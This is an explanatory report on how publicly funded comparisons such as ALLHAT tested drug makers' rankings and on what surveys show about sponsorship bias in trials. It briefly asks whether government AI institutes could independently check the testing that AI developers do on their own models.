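# Publicly funded drug comparisons that overturned industry-favored rankings, and whether state AI institutes can provide a similar check

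## Why drug makers' rankings need an outside test

A publicly funded drug comparison is a clinical trial, funded mainly by a government, that compares two or more treatments for the same disease. The best-known examples are two American trials. ALLHAT, published in 2002, compared an old, cheap blood pressure drug with newer ones, and CATIE, published in 2005, did something similar for schizophrenia. In both trials, the older drug did about as well as most of its rivals on the main outcome, though how much that proves is still disputed. The newer drugs cost more and were heavily promoted. These basic comparisons were still missing after years of sales because regulators generally don't require them to approve a drug.

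### What approval requires

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it in people and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The approval statute (available in full on govinfo, the US government's publishing service) requires the FDA to refuse a drug if the safety tests are inadequate or show harm, if the manufacturing is poor, if the labeling is misleading, or if the company lacks "substantial evidence", normally from well-controlled trials, that the drug has the effect its label claims. The statute does not list being worse than a drug already on sale as a ground for refusal, so a company can meet the standard by showing that its drug works better than a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient.

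Many new drugs are approved without being tested against another active treatment in their main trials. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) examined the 75 pivotal trials, the ones on which the FDA chiefly relied, behind the 49 new drugs it approved in 2020. Of these trials, 39 compared the new drug with a placebo or an inactive base such as a plain cream, and only 15 compared it with an active treatment. The other 21 used past patients or other outside data for comparison, or had no comparison group. An earlier review cited in the paper found that the use of active comparators fell from 44% in 1995–1997 to 29% in 2015–2017.

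Nikolas Goldberg and colleagues reviewed the approval files of drugs that the FDA cleared between 2000 and 2010 and found that about half of the drugs had at least some data against another treatment at the time of approval, as Medical Xpress (2011) reported. But such a count includes any active comparator, even one that few doctors would choose.

Germany has a stricter standard, because a public body, the Federal Joint Committee, names the standard therapy that makers should compare each new drug with. Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026), in *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, applied its rulings to 321 uses of new drugs that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved from 2011 to 2024. In 58% of them, the maker had tested the drug against an appropriate comparator in at least one group of patients; in 36%, it had done so in every group. The share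 tested appropriately in at least one group fell from 78% for approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% for those in 2023–2024. Over the same years, the share of trials with no comparison group rose from 3% to 25%. Some of the decline in appropriate comparisons may be an artifact, since the committee usually rules years after a trial began, and the therapy it names may not have been standard when the company designed the trial. Glaus and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

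A trial can include a rival drug without comparing the new drug with it. *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency* covers 27 approvals of drugs for psychiatric conditions and addiction. For one of them, a drug for alcohol problems, the EMA's experts considered a comparison unnecessary. In 21 of the other 26, the company presented no evidence that its product was better than an active drug. Nine of those 21 files contained an active drug arm, but only to check that the trial could detect a working treatment, and nobody compared the new drug with the active one.

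Drug companies have little reason to run neutral comparisons of their products against competitors'. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) examined 577 randomized trials involving the 15 companies with the most trials registered in 2006. Of these trials, 82% had only one company as a sponsor, and 67% compared only treatments belonging to the same company. Only 18 trials compared different companies' drugs and had two or more industry sponsors. One company alone paid for most of the other trials that included a competitor's product.

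Regulators have fair reasons to approve a drug before anyone has ranked it against its rivals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out in *New Drug Approval* (2010) that a drug that works no better than an old one may still be safer, easier to take, cheaper or less likely to interact with other medicines. Patients who fail on one drug also need another to try. When consumer groups and some physicians pressed for mandatory comparisons before approval, companies objected that this would add to the cost of an already expensive process, according to The Health Care Blog's *FDA should add a comparative effectiveness arm to final trials* (2011). But this leaves open who will rank the drug later, and Glaus and colleagues note that comparative data missing at approval seldom appear afterward.

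When independent comparisons are missing, marketing can influence which drugs doctors prescribe. *Clinical Trials Design Lessons From the CATIE Study* reports that advertising for each of the newer schizophrenia drugs seemed to be shaping prescriptions when few independent direct comparisons existed. Doctors may also treat FDA approval as evidence of how a drug compares with others. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed 692 internists and specialists nationally, and 73% wrongly believed that approval typically means a drug is as effective as others approved for the same condition, according to RAPS (2016). Deak (2016) reproduces the question in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*. About 40% of the doctors contacted never replied, so the exact share is uncertain, but even a much smaller share would mean that many prescribers assume someone has already compared the drugs.

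### How a head-to-head trial works

A head-to-head trial randomly assigns patients to two or more active treatments. The sponsor, who pays for the study, usually chooses the comparator (the treatment its product is tested against) and the comparator's dose, and these choices can decide the result. Too low a dose of the rival drug makes the sponsor's product look more effective, while too high a dose makes it look easier to tolerate.

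Randomization means that chance alone decides which treatment a patient gets. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their healthier patients, making it seem to work better than it does. Randomization tends to even out such differences between the groups, including those nobody has thought to measure. It also lets statisticians calculate how large a difference in results between the groups luck could produce. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to an international standard for reporting trials, adds that the person enrolling patients must not be able to predict the next assignment, or the same bias returns.

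Blinding keeps patients, doctors, outcome assessors or data analysts from knowing who received which treatment. It matters most when the outcome depends on judgment. For example, a psychiatrist who expects the new drug to work may give the same interview a better score if they know the patient took it.

Every trial measures many things, and investigators should name one in advance as the primary outcome. This is the result that matters most to patients and doctors, and it determines how many patients the trial needs. All other measures are secondary outcomes. Investigators should choose the primary outcome in advance because, at the usual threshold of significance, about one in twenty comparisons between identical drugs will show a "difference" by luck. A sponsor with forty measures to pick from will probably find something to advertise. The rule is easy to break. Hopewell and colleagues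 cite a study of 102 trials in which 62% of the published reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome since the protocol, the plan that investigators write before the trial starts.

Researchers often report results as a relative risk, which is the risk of an event in one group divided by the risk in the other. Suppose 8 of every 100 patients on a new drug have a heart attack, compared with 10 of every 100 on an old one. The relative risk is 0.8. An advertisement can correctly present this as a 20% reduction, but readers also need the absolute difference, which is 2 percentage points.

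Both figures are estimates, and another sample of patients would have given slightly different ones. A confidence interval shows the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. A larger trial narrows this range, but halving its width takes about four times as many patients.

### Better, no worse, or the same

Most disputes over public drug comparisons are about what a trial shows when it has no clear winner. In an invented example, investigators give a new drug to 200 patients and an old one to another 200. Of these patients, 51% improve on the new drug and 50% on the old one, a 1-percentage-point advantage for the new drug with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to +11.

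A superiority trial shows that one treatment is better only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. This trial's interval includes zero, so neither drug has proved superior. The data also don't show that the two are equally good, because the new drug could be 11 points better or 9 points worse, and either difference would matter to patients.

To show equivalence, investigators must first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If the margin is 5 points, the whole confidence interval must lie between −5 and +5. A non-inferiority trial only has to show that the new drug is no more than 5 points worse. The interval from −9 to +11 fails both tests. With 2,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, it would shrink to about −2 to +4, which would show equivalence.

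The table applies the 5-point margin to several possible results. Positive numbers favor the new drug.

| Interval (percentage points) | New drug superior? | New drug non-inferior? | Drugs equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 to +10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −2 to +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to +11 | No | No | No |
| −4 to −1 | No; the old drug is better | Yes | Yes |
| −12 to −6 | No; the old drug is better | No | No |

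In the fourth row, the new drug counts as non-inferior even though the old one is better, because the difference is smaller than the margin. The verdict therefore depends on who sets the margin and how wide they make it. Among the drugs the FDA approved on non-inferiority evidence in the applications GAO reviewed, most margins were between 5% and 20%, and 10% was the most common.

Non-inferiority trials can also make a poor drug look as good as its comparator if patients skip their pills, because the two groups' results become more similar. In a superiority trial, skipped pills make it harder for the sponsor to show that its drug is better. GAO describes another concern, called "biocreep." If each new drug may be slightly worse than the last and then becomes the comparator for the next, a series of successful trials could end in a drug no better than placebo.

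*Clinical Trials Design Lessons From the CATIE Study* compares a non-significant result in a superiority trial to a "hung jury" because it does not show that the drugs are equivalent. It recommends that investigators publish the confidence interval for every pair of drugs, so that readers can see whether the trial showed equivalence or was too small to tell. Proving equivalence generally takes more patients than proving superiority. In the paper's example, a superiority trial needs 270 patients per group and an equivalence trial needs 362.

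### What counts as public, and what counts as overturned

This report counts a trial as publicly funded if a government pays most of the cost and controls the protocol, even if drug makers donate pills or money. Control matters more than the exact share of the cost because whoever writes the protocol picks the comparator, the dose and the primary outcome. Hopewell and colleagues find no agreed sum above which a company's contribution becomes a problem, and consider it unclear whether the money matters less than the influence that comes with it. Published funding statements are also unreliable. In one review that they cite, 26 of 54 trials that reported only non-profit funding had also received undisclosed company support.

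Public funding does not make a trial neutral either. Governments buy many drugs, so they have a financial interest in finding that the cheaper one is good enough. Researchers have studied pressure from non-commercial funders far less than pressure from companies.

Saying that such a trial "overturned" a ranking can mean three things. The trial may show that the old drug is better, with the whole confidence interval for the difference in its favor. It may show that the two drugs are equivalent, which removes the medical case for paying more for the new one unless it has some other advantage. Or it may not find the advantage claimed for the new drug.

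That last outcome is the easiest to overstate, and how much it counts against a drug maker's claim depends on the size of the claim. Suppose the maker of the new drug in the invented example had promised that 15 more patients in every hundred would improve. An interval from −9 to +11 excludes 15, so the trial has refuted that promise, even though it hasn't shown that either drug is better or that the two are equal. If the maker had promised 5 more in every hundred, the same trial would have neither confirmed nor refuted the promise.

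Like drug makers, companies that develop advanced AI models test their own products. They look for dangerous abilities and behavior and publish the results themselves. Some governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have set up institutes that also test the models. Can those institutes check the developers' reports as public trials have checked drug makers' claims?

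## Surveys of many trials: how results differ with the funder

A single trial can't show whether its sponsor's money affected the result, because nobody knows what the same trial would have found under another funder. Researchers have grouped large numbers of trials by who paid and compared the results. Most of these surveys find that company-funded trials favor the new drug, or the sponsor's own drug, more often than other trials do, but the reason is much harder to establish.

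### Three drugs that all beat each other

Second-generation antipsychotics are schizophrenia drugs sold mostly since the 1990s. By the early 2000s, they had largely replaced older drugs in rich countries, and their makers were testing them against each other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of head-to-head trials of these drugs. Companies had helped pay for 33 of them. The main analysis covered 30 of these 33, leaving out two with no abstract and one in which the company had no say over the data.

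The researchers replaced the drug names in each abstract with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and the doses with "x". A psychiatrist and an internist, neither of whom knew who had funded the trials, then scored each abstract from 1 to 6 according to which drug it favored. They agreed on which drug each abstract favored, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) it was the sponsor's. The same was true of 19 of the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review.

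The scale had no midpoint. An abstract that described the drugs as about equal, with minor advantages for the sponsor's, scored 4 and counted as a win. The 90% is therefore the share of abstracts that leaned toward the sponsor's drug, and the share of trials that proved it superior was probably lower. The raters also did not score the nine trials without company funding, so there was no comparison group. Those trials were small, with 9 to 113 patients per group.

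The contradictions between trials are more informative than the 90% figure. Trials of the same two drugs, such as Eli Lilly's olanzapine and Janssen's risperidone, reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid. Across several drugs, the results form the circle in the paper's title, in which olanzapine is better than risperidone, risperidone is better than quetiapine, and quetiapine is better than olanzapine. These claims could all be true only if "better" meant something different each time, such as fewer symptoms in one trial and less weight gain in another, but then none of the trials would have shown that its drug was better overall.

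The circle also weakens a common defense of company trials, that companies pay only for comparisons they expect to win. This could explain why a company with a good drug keeps beating a weak rival, but not why each maker wins when it tests the same two drugs, unless each chose the patients, doses or outcomes that suited its own product.

### How design choices can favor the sponsor

Two of the researchers, who knew the sponsors, then read the full reports to look for such choices. Doses were a frequent problem. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses cause more movement disorders without working better. Janssen, which makes risperidone, used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, or less in elderly patients. Competitors consistently used more, and several of their trials allowed up to 12 mg. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which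 ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Clozapine is often given when other drugs have failed, and 600 mg or even 900 mg had worked well in such patients, but the average dose in some trials was under 400 mg.

How quickly doses rise matters too. Doctors have to increase risperidone and clozapine gradually but can start olanzapine at a full dose. In a trial lasting a few weeks, patients whose doses rise gradually spend less time at a dose that works. Raising the dose faster would solve that problem but might cause more side effects.

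Entry criteria can handicap a drug that has been on sale for longer. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were compared with it. Some patients in those trials could already have tried risperidone without success, and the investigators seldom reported whether they had excluded them. Trials in "treatment-resistant" patients sometimes also admitted people who had merely been unable to tolerate an earlier drug, which makes it unclear what a good result means.

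The clearest statistical problem was the non-inferiority margin. Two trials would have declared a drug non-inferior if it kept just over 60% of the comparator's effect. One research group corrected for multiple comparisons in some of its studies of memory and thinking but not in a similar one. Investigators could also choose whether to carry each dropout's last score forward to the end of the trial or count only the patients who stayed. In one report, the first method showed no significant difference, and the authors presented the results of the second in detail.

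A company can determine a trial's result in advance by choosing which outcome to measure. For example, if its drug causes little weight gain, it can compare the drug with one known to cause a lot and make weight the main outcome. Weill Cornell describes a review of 216 trials of invasive heart treatments from 2008 to 2019, which found that industry-sponsored trials were less likely to measure the most clinically important outcomes.

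Wording and repeated publication can also favor the sponsor's drug. Reports described good results at length and put bad ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. One abstract gave the statistical significance of a side effect that favored the sponsor's drug but not of those that counted against it. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences with different first authors, so one study could look like several independent ones. Readers often can't tell how much say the sponsor had in a trial. UCSF's *Drug company funding of drug trials greatly influences outcome* (2007) describes a survey from the same year in which about a third of drug trials disclosed no funding source, and only about a fifth of those declaring industry money explained the sponsor's role.

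Heres and colleagues had no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Proof would require repeating the trial without the suspect feature. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think that sponsors were trying to mislead. They also thought many company trials were better run than independent ones. Their simplest remedy was to ask the rival company to suggest the dose for its own drug.

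### Beyond schizophrenia

The pattern holds well outside psychiatry. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) sampled a random half of the trial reports published in 2011 and indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, and kept the 319 trials that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182 of these (57%). Because company trials were larger, they included 82.3% of the 289,718 participants.

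In 249 of the 319 trials, the treatments belonged to different companies, but only three trials were jointly funded by companies with competing treatments. Joint funding would make it harder to bias a trial toward one drug, since each company would object to a bad dose of its own.

A result counted as favorable in the survey if the experimental treatment met the trial's goal, whether superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, on at least one main outcome. About 82% of company-funded trials had favorable results, compared with 63% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.7). The ratio stayed at 2.8 after adjustment for sample size and type of design. Company-funded trials had favorable results about 1.3 times as often as the others. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which were about 4.6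 to 1 for company-funded trials and 1.7 to 1 for the others.

Company-funded non-inferiority and equivalence trials had favorable results in 55 of 57 cases, but this may have more to do with the design than with the money. A letter by Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, pointed out that 20 of the 28 such trials without company funding had also succeeded. In their own collection of 175 non-inferiority comparisons published between 1993 and 2009, 83% were favorable, with no important difference by funder. Any sponsor can expect a good result from a non-inferiority trial, though companies in the 2011 sample used non-inferiority or equivalence designs somewhat more often than non-profit funders did (31% of trials against 24%).

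Flacco and colleagues offered four explanations for the overall gap. Company trials might succeed more often because they are more rigorous. Companies might pay only for trials they are likely to win, having dropped weak drugs after earlier, smaller studies. They might choose comparators and outcomes that help their product, or they might leave bad results unpublished. Flacco and colleagues could not determine from the survey how much each explanation contributed.

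In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) settled a lawsuit with New York State by agreeing to post the results of all its trials, published or not, which made it possible to test the last explanation. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared the company's 40 cancer trials with 77 from a publicly sponsored Canadian group. The new treatment was significantly better in 42% of GSK's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian ones. Hidden trials can't explain that gap, because the count included unpublished trials from both GSK and the Canadian group.

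However, the two organizations had tested different things. About three-quarters of GSK's comparisons were of anti-nausea drugs, while nearly half of the Canadian ones had survival as their primary outcome. New treatments did little for survival in either set of trials. Among anti-nausea drugs alone, the average effects were almost the same, although there were too few trials to rule out a difference. The overall gap also disappeared in the last decade of the data. Some of the apparent bias in a simple count may therefore come from which questions companies choose to study.

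### The same two drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024, *Journal of Political Economy*) compares trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials of the same drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in one.

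Counting how often companies' drugs win mixes the effect of funding with the quality of the drugs. Oostrom found that companies test better drugs than other funders and pick weaker comparators, so they would win more often even if every trial were fair. Neither advantage can explain why results change with the funder when trials compare the same two drugs.

For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine with company involvement, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials without company involvement, 25% improved on the drug and 23% on placebo, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine versus placebo is the gap between those two differences, or 14 points.

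The full analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. To combine different rating scales, it measures results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the results vary. On average, a drug beat the placebo or weakest drug in the comparison by 0.35 standard deviations. When the drug's maker was involved, this advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger, about half the average, than for the same drug in the same pairing without its maker (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27). A drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial when its maker was involved.

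For trials that compared two active drugs, the effect was again about half the average advantage. For antipsychotics alone, it was 0.09 and not statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.21, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one as large as in the whole sample.

The method still assumes that trials of the same pair of drugs are otherwise equally good tests. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, and a newly approved drug's early trials may have overstated its benefit by chance. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect of sponsorship from 0.17 to 0.14.

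Unlike Heres and colleagues, Oostrom found little sign that trial design was responsible. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients. Differences in the recorded features of trials and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, although the confidence interval ran from −38% to 45%. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because about three-quarters of Oostrom's data came from antidepressant trials, while the dosing problems that Heres and colleagues described involved antipsychotics. Oostrom also used one standard outcome for each type of drug, so the estimate excludes any advantage a sponsor gains from wording or from choosing a flattering measure.

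Unpublished trials seem to matter much more. A sponsored drug's trial was more likely to appear in print if the drug did well, and for unsponsored drugs this link was weak. How much of the sponsorship effect this explains depends on how many trials are missing:

| Assumption about missing trials | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| None are missing beyond the 77 unpublished trials in the data | About 20% |
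| Each of those 77 stands for four trials | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, is one of four | About 90% |

The factor of four comes from a public registry, where Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010 but had results for only 23% of them. The calculation assumes that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones researchers have obtained, and its margins of error are wide, so the 90% is the top of a range.

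If hidden trials are the main cause of the sponsorship effect, the effect should shrink when hiding them becomes harder. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse trials that investigators had not registered before enrolling patients. The effect was 0.22 before the change and about 0.07 after it. Other rules on disclosure changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

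### How often public trials go against the new treatment

Paul Ridker and Jose Torres examined cardiology trials that compared treatments and were published in three leading journals from 2000 to 2005, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* The newer treatment came out ahead in 67.2% of trials funded only by for-profit organizations and in 49.0% of those with non-profit funding, which includes government money. For drugs alone, the figures were 65.5% and 39.5%. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* reports a similar gap in a later count of registered cardiovascular trials with known results. In that count, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials met their goal, compared with 7 of 28 others.

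These figures don't distinguish trials that the older treatment won from trials with no clear winner. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) separated the two for 55 large heart trials supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the US agency behind ALLHAT. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on. One trial in each period found harm, and the rest were null, meaning that the confidence interval was compatible with no difference. The null trials include all three parts of ALLHAT.

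The change coincided with registration. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which investigators might have presented as the main result if they had not already named one. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline, since there were few trials and ordinary heart care was improving too. Company money does not seem to have prevented null results, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or donated drugs. But only five of the 55 trials used an active comparator, so they provide little evidence about how old and new drugs compare.

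British data come closer to that question. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 51 superiority trials from the Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, a public funder that publishes all its trials. Of their 85 main comparisons, 72 were between active treatments. The new treatment was significantly better in 19% and the control in 5%. Another 22% showed equivalence by the trial's own standard, and 24% could not rule out an important difference in either direction. The remaining comparisons were also inconclusive but leaned one way. But only four of the 51 trials tested drugs. Most of the others tested things like surgery, therapy or how services are organized.

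The table compares these results with those from two other collections of trials. One is a set of cancer trials from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which Dent and Raftery used for comparison. The other comes from *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, regardless of who funded them.

| Collection | Results counted | New treatment significantly better | Control significantly better |
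|---|---|---|---|
| British HTA trials | 85 | 19% | 5% |
| NCI cancer trials | 654 | 27% | 7% |
| NHLBI trials before 2000 | 30 | 57% | 3% |
| NHLBI trials from 2000 on | 25 | 8% | 4% |
| Mega-trials | 120 | 28% | 7% |

The control treatment won in 3% to 7% of cases. Some controls were placebos, and no collection of trials examines heavily promoted drugs separately, so the rate at which public trials overturn a drug maker's ranking is unknown. Clear wins for the older treatment are probably rare, while equivalent or unclear results are common.

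ALLHAT and CATIE are therefore not typical of public trials. People remember them because a cheap old drug did about as well as expensive new ones, or better. When the promoted drug wins a public trial, the result only confirms what doctors are already prescribing, and few people write about it. Public funders also tend to choose comparisons where the new drug's advantage is already in doubt, because randomizing patients is generally considered ethical only when experts are unsure which treatment is better. So even if public trials often overturned the rankings they tested, this would not mean that most claims by drug makers are wrong.

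Selecting surprising results also selects results that arose by chance. Dent and Raftery counted four statistically significant wins for the control among the 85 British comparisons, but chance alone would have produced about two if the treatments in every comparison had been equally good.

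## ALLHAT: an old diuretic against three newer blood pressure drugs

ALLHAT, the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial, ran from 1994 to 2002. Its investigators tested whether three newer, more expensive kinds of blood pressure drug prevented more heart attacks than an old diuretic. They found no difference in heart attacks, but still recommended the diuretic as the first drug to try, because it was cheaper and because patients taking it had less heart failure. Critics have disputed that second reason ever since.

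### Why the trial seemed necessary

Thiazide-type diuretics lower blood pressure by making the kidneys excrete salt and water. By the early 1990s, there was good evidence that they work. In one placebo-controlled trial in older people, treatment based on one of these drugs, chlorthalidone, reduced strokes by 37%, major coronary events by 27% and heart failure by 49%.

Even so, diuretics' share of US blood pressure prescriptions fell from 56% in 1982 to 27% in 1992, according to *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor* (Furberg, Wright and colleagues, 2002), the main report of ALLHAT's results. The paper cites an estimate that the health system would have saved $3.1 billion on drugs if doctors had kept prescribing as they did in 1982.

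Three newer types of drugs took the diuretics' place. Calcium channel blockers relax the walls of the arteries, ACE inhibitors reduce the body's production of a hormone that narrows them, and alpha-blockers block nerve signals that tighten them. Drug makers promoted all three, but doctors also had medical reasons to switch. Diuretics can lower potassium and raise blood sugar and cholesterol, and many doctors expected these effects to offset some of the benefit. They also hoped the newer drugs would protect the heart in ways beyond lowering blood pressure.

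Little evidence supported either belief. Companies won approval by showing that their drugs lowered blood pressure, because regulators and doctors assumed that lower pressure would mean fewer heart attacks and strokes, whichever drug produced it. Placebo-controlled trials in the 1990s showed that ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers prevent cardiovascular disease, but didn't show whether they prevent more of it than a diuretic does.

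### Design and funding

The trial enrolled 42,418 patients between February 1994 and January 1998 at 623 centers in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. All were at least 55 and had high blood pressure plus another risk factor for coronary heart disease, such as diabetes, smoking or an earlier heart attack. The investigators excluded people with known heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. In the three groups that finished the trial, patients were 67 years old on average; 47% were women, 35% were black and 36% had diabetes.

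A computer assigned each patient at random to one of four drugs:

| Drug | Class | Daily dose | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorthalidone | Thiazide-type diuretic | 12.5–25 mg | 15,255 |
| Amlodipine | Calcium channel blocker | 2.5–10 mg | 9,048 |
| Lisinopril | ACE inhibitor | 10–40 mg | 9,054 |
| Doxazosin | Alpha-blocker | 2–8 mg | 9,061 |

The diuretic group was the largest because it was compared with each of the three newer drugs. The drugs came in identical capsules, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. Doctors could raise the dose up to twice to bring a patient's pressure below 140/90. Chlorthalidone had only two doses, so the first step for those patients was a sham increase that kept them on 12.5 mg.

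Two other features of the design became important in the later dispute. First, if the study drug alone was not enough, doctors could add atenolol (a beta-blocker, which slows the heart), clonidine or reserpine, and then hydralazine. Second, about 90% of the patients were already taking blood pressure drugs when they joined, and they switched to the study drug without a break.

The primary outcome was death from coronary heart disease or a nonfatal heart attack. ALLHAT was a superiority trial, with an 83% chance of detecting a 16% reduction in that risk. Because any of the three newer drugs could beat the diuretic by luck, the investigators set a stricter significance threshold, about 1 in 56 instead of the usual 1 in 20. They also named four main secondary outcomes in advance: death from any cause, stroke, a wider group of coronary problems, and "combined cardiovascular disease", which included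 all the coronary problems plus stroke, heart failure, milder angina and blocked arteries in the limbs.

The trial cost $130 million, according to KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase*, which summarizes a New York Times article. The 2002 paper discloses that Pfizer donated amlodipine and doxazosin, AstraZeneca donated lisinopril and atenolol, and Bristol-Myers Squibb donated a statin for a cholesterol trial in some of the same patients. Pfizer also gave money, but the paper does not state how much. The American Prospect's *evidence fails* reports that Pfizer paid $40 million to get doxazosin, which it sold as Cardura, into the trial.

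Even if that $40 million was part of the $130 million, public money covered more than two-thirds of the cost. Apart from running the study centers, NHLBI, the US agency behind the trial, also took part in everything, including the analysis and the decision to publish. But 11 of the 13 steering committee members disclosed ties to Pfizer, such as consulting fees, grants or stock. Any influence from those ties should have favored Pfizer's two drugs, and neither beat the diuretic.

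### The doxazosin group stops early

In January 2000, independent reviewers recommended ending the doxazosin part of the trial, and NHLBI agreed. *Major Cardiovascular Events in Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Doxazosin vs Chlorthalidone* (2000) gives the data behind the decision. After a median of 3.3 years, the two groups had almost the same risk of the primary outcome (relative risk 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.17). But over four years, 8.13% of the doxazosin group developed heart failure, compared with 4.45% of the chlorthalidone group (relative risk 2.04, interval 1.79 to 2.32). Strokes were 19% more common with doxazosin, and combined cardiovascular disease 25% more common.

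Continuing would also have taught researchers little, because even if doxazosin had reduced coronary risk by 16% for the rest of the trial, the chance of showing a significant benefit by the end was only 1%.

Doxazosin lowered systolic pressure, the upper number in a reading, by 2 to 3 mm Hg less than chlorthalidone did. From earlier trials, the investigators estimated that a 3 mm Hg difference could raise the risk of heart failure by 10% to 20%, far less than the doubling seen in the trial. The same difference in pressure could explain much of the difference in strokes and angina.

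ALLHAT had no placebo group, so it can't show whether doxazosin causes heart failure or only prevents less of it than a diuretic does. Jeffrey Cutler, the trial's project officer, stressed this in NHLBI's *Clinical Alert*. The alert advised patients on alpha-blockers to talk to their doctors about alternatives. About 1 million Americans were then taking an alpha-blocker for high blood pressure.

*Efficacy and safety of adrenergic alpha-1 receptor antagonists in older adults* reports that no later study is known to have reproduced the heart failure result. It cites ASCOT, a British and Scandinavian trial that found no excess of heart failure over a median of 12 months. But the patients in ASCOT took doxazosin as a third drug, after others had failed to control their blood pressure. ALLHAT tested it as the first drug, so both findings can be right.

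### The 2002 results

The other three groups continued until March 2002, for an average of 4.9 years per patient. The table gives the percentage of patients with each outcome within six years. Relative risks above 1 favor chlorthalidone.

| Outcome | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril | Relative risk, amlodipine | Relative risk, lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary death or heart attack (primary) | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 0.98 (0.90–1.07) | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) |
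| Death from any cause | 17.3% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 0.96 (0.89–1.02) | 1.00 (0.94–1.08) |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 0.93 (0.82–1.06) | 1.15 (1.02–1.30) |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 1.38 (1.25–1.52) | 1.19 (1.07–1.31) |
| Combined cardiovascular disease | 30.9% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.04 (0.99–1.09) | 1.10 (1.05–1.16) |

The primary outcome occurred in 2,956 patients, at nearly the same rate in each group. Both confidence intervals exclude the 16% reduction that the trial was designed to detect, so neither newer drug has an advantage of that size over chlorthalidone. The investigators had not set a margin for equivalence, but the intervals are narrow. For amlodipine, the interval runs from roughly 12 fewer to 8 more coronary deaths and heart attacks per 1,000 patients over six years.

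Because some patients changed drugs, ALLHAT may have understated the differences between the drugs. After five years, about 80% of the chlorthalidone group were still taking a diuretic, about 80% of the amlodipine group a calcium channel blocker, and 73% of the lisinopril group an ACE inhibitor. However, the results of placebo-controlled trials are consistent with ALLHAT's. Chlorthalidone reduced major coronary events by 27% in one trial, and a calcium channel blocker reduced them by 30% in a similar trial.

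The clearest difference was in heart failure. Out of every 1,000 patients on each drug, 102 on amlodipine developed it within six years, compared with 77 on chlorthalidone. That is one extra case for every 40 people treated with amlodipine instead of chlorthalidone. Even so, slightly fewer patients on amlodipine died during the trial, though that difference could be due to chance.

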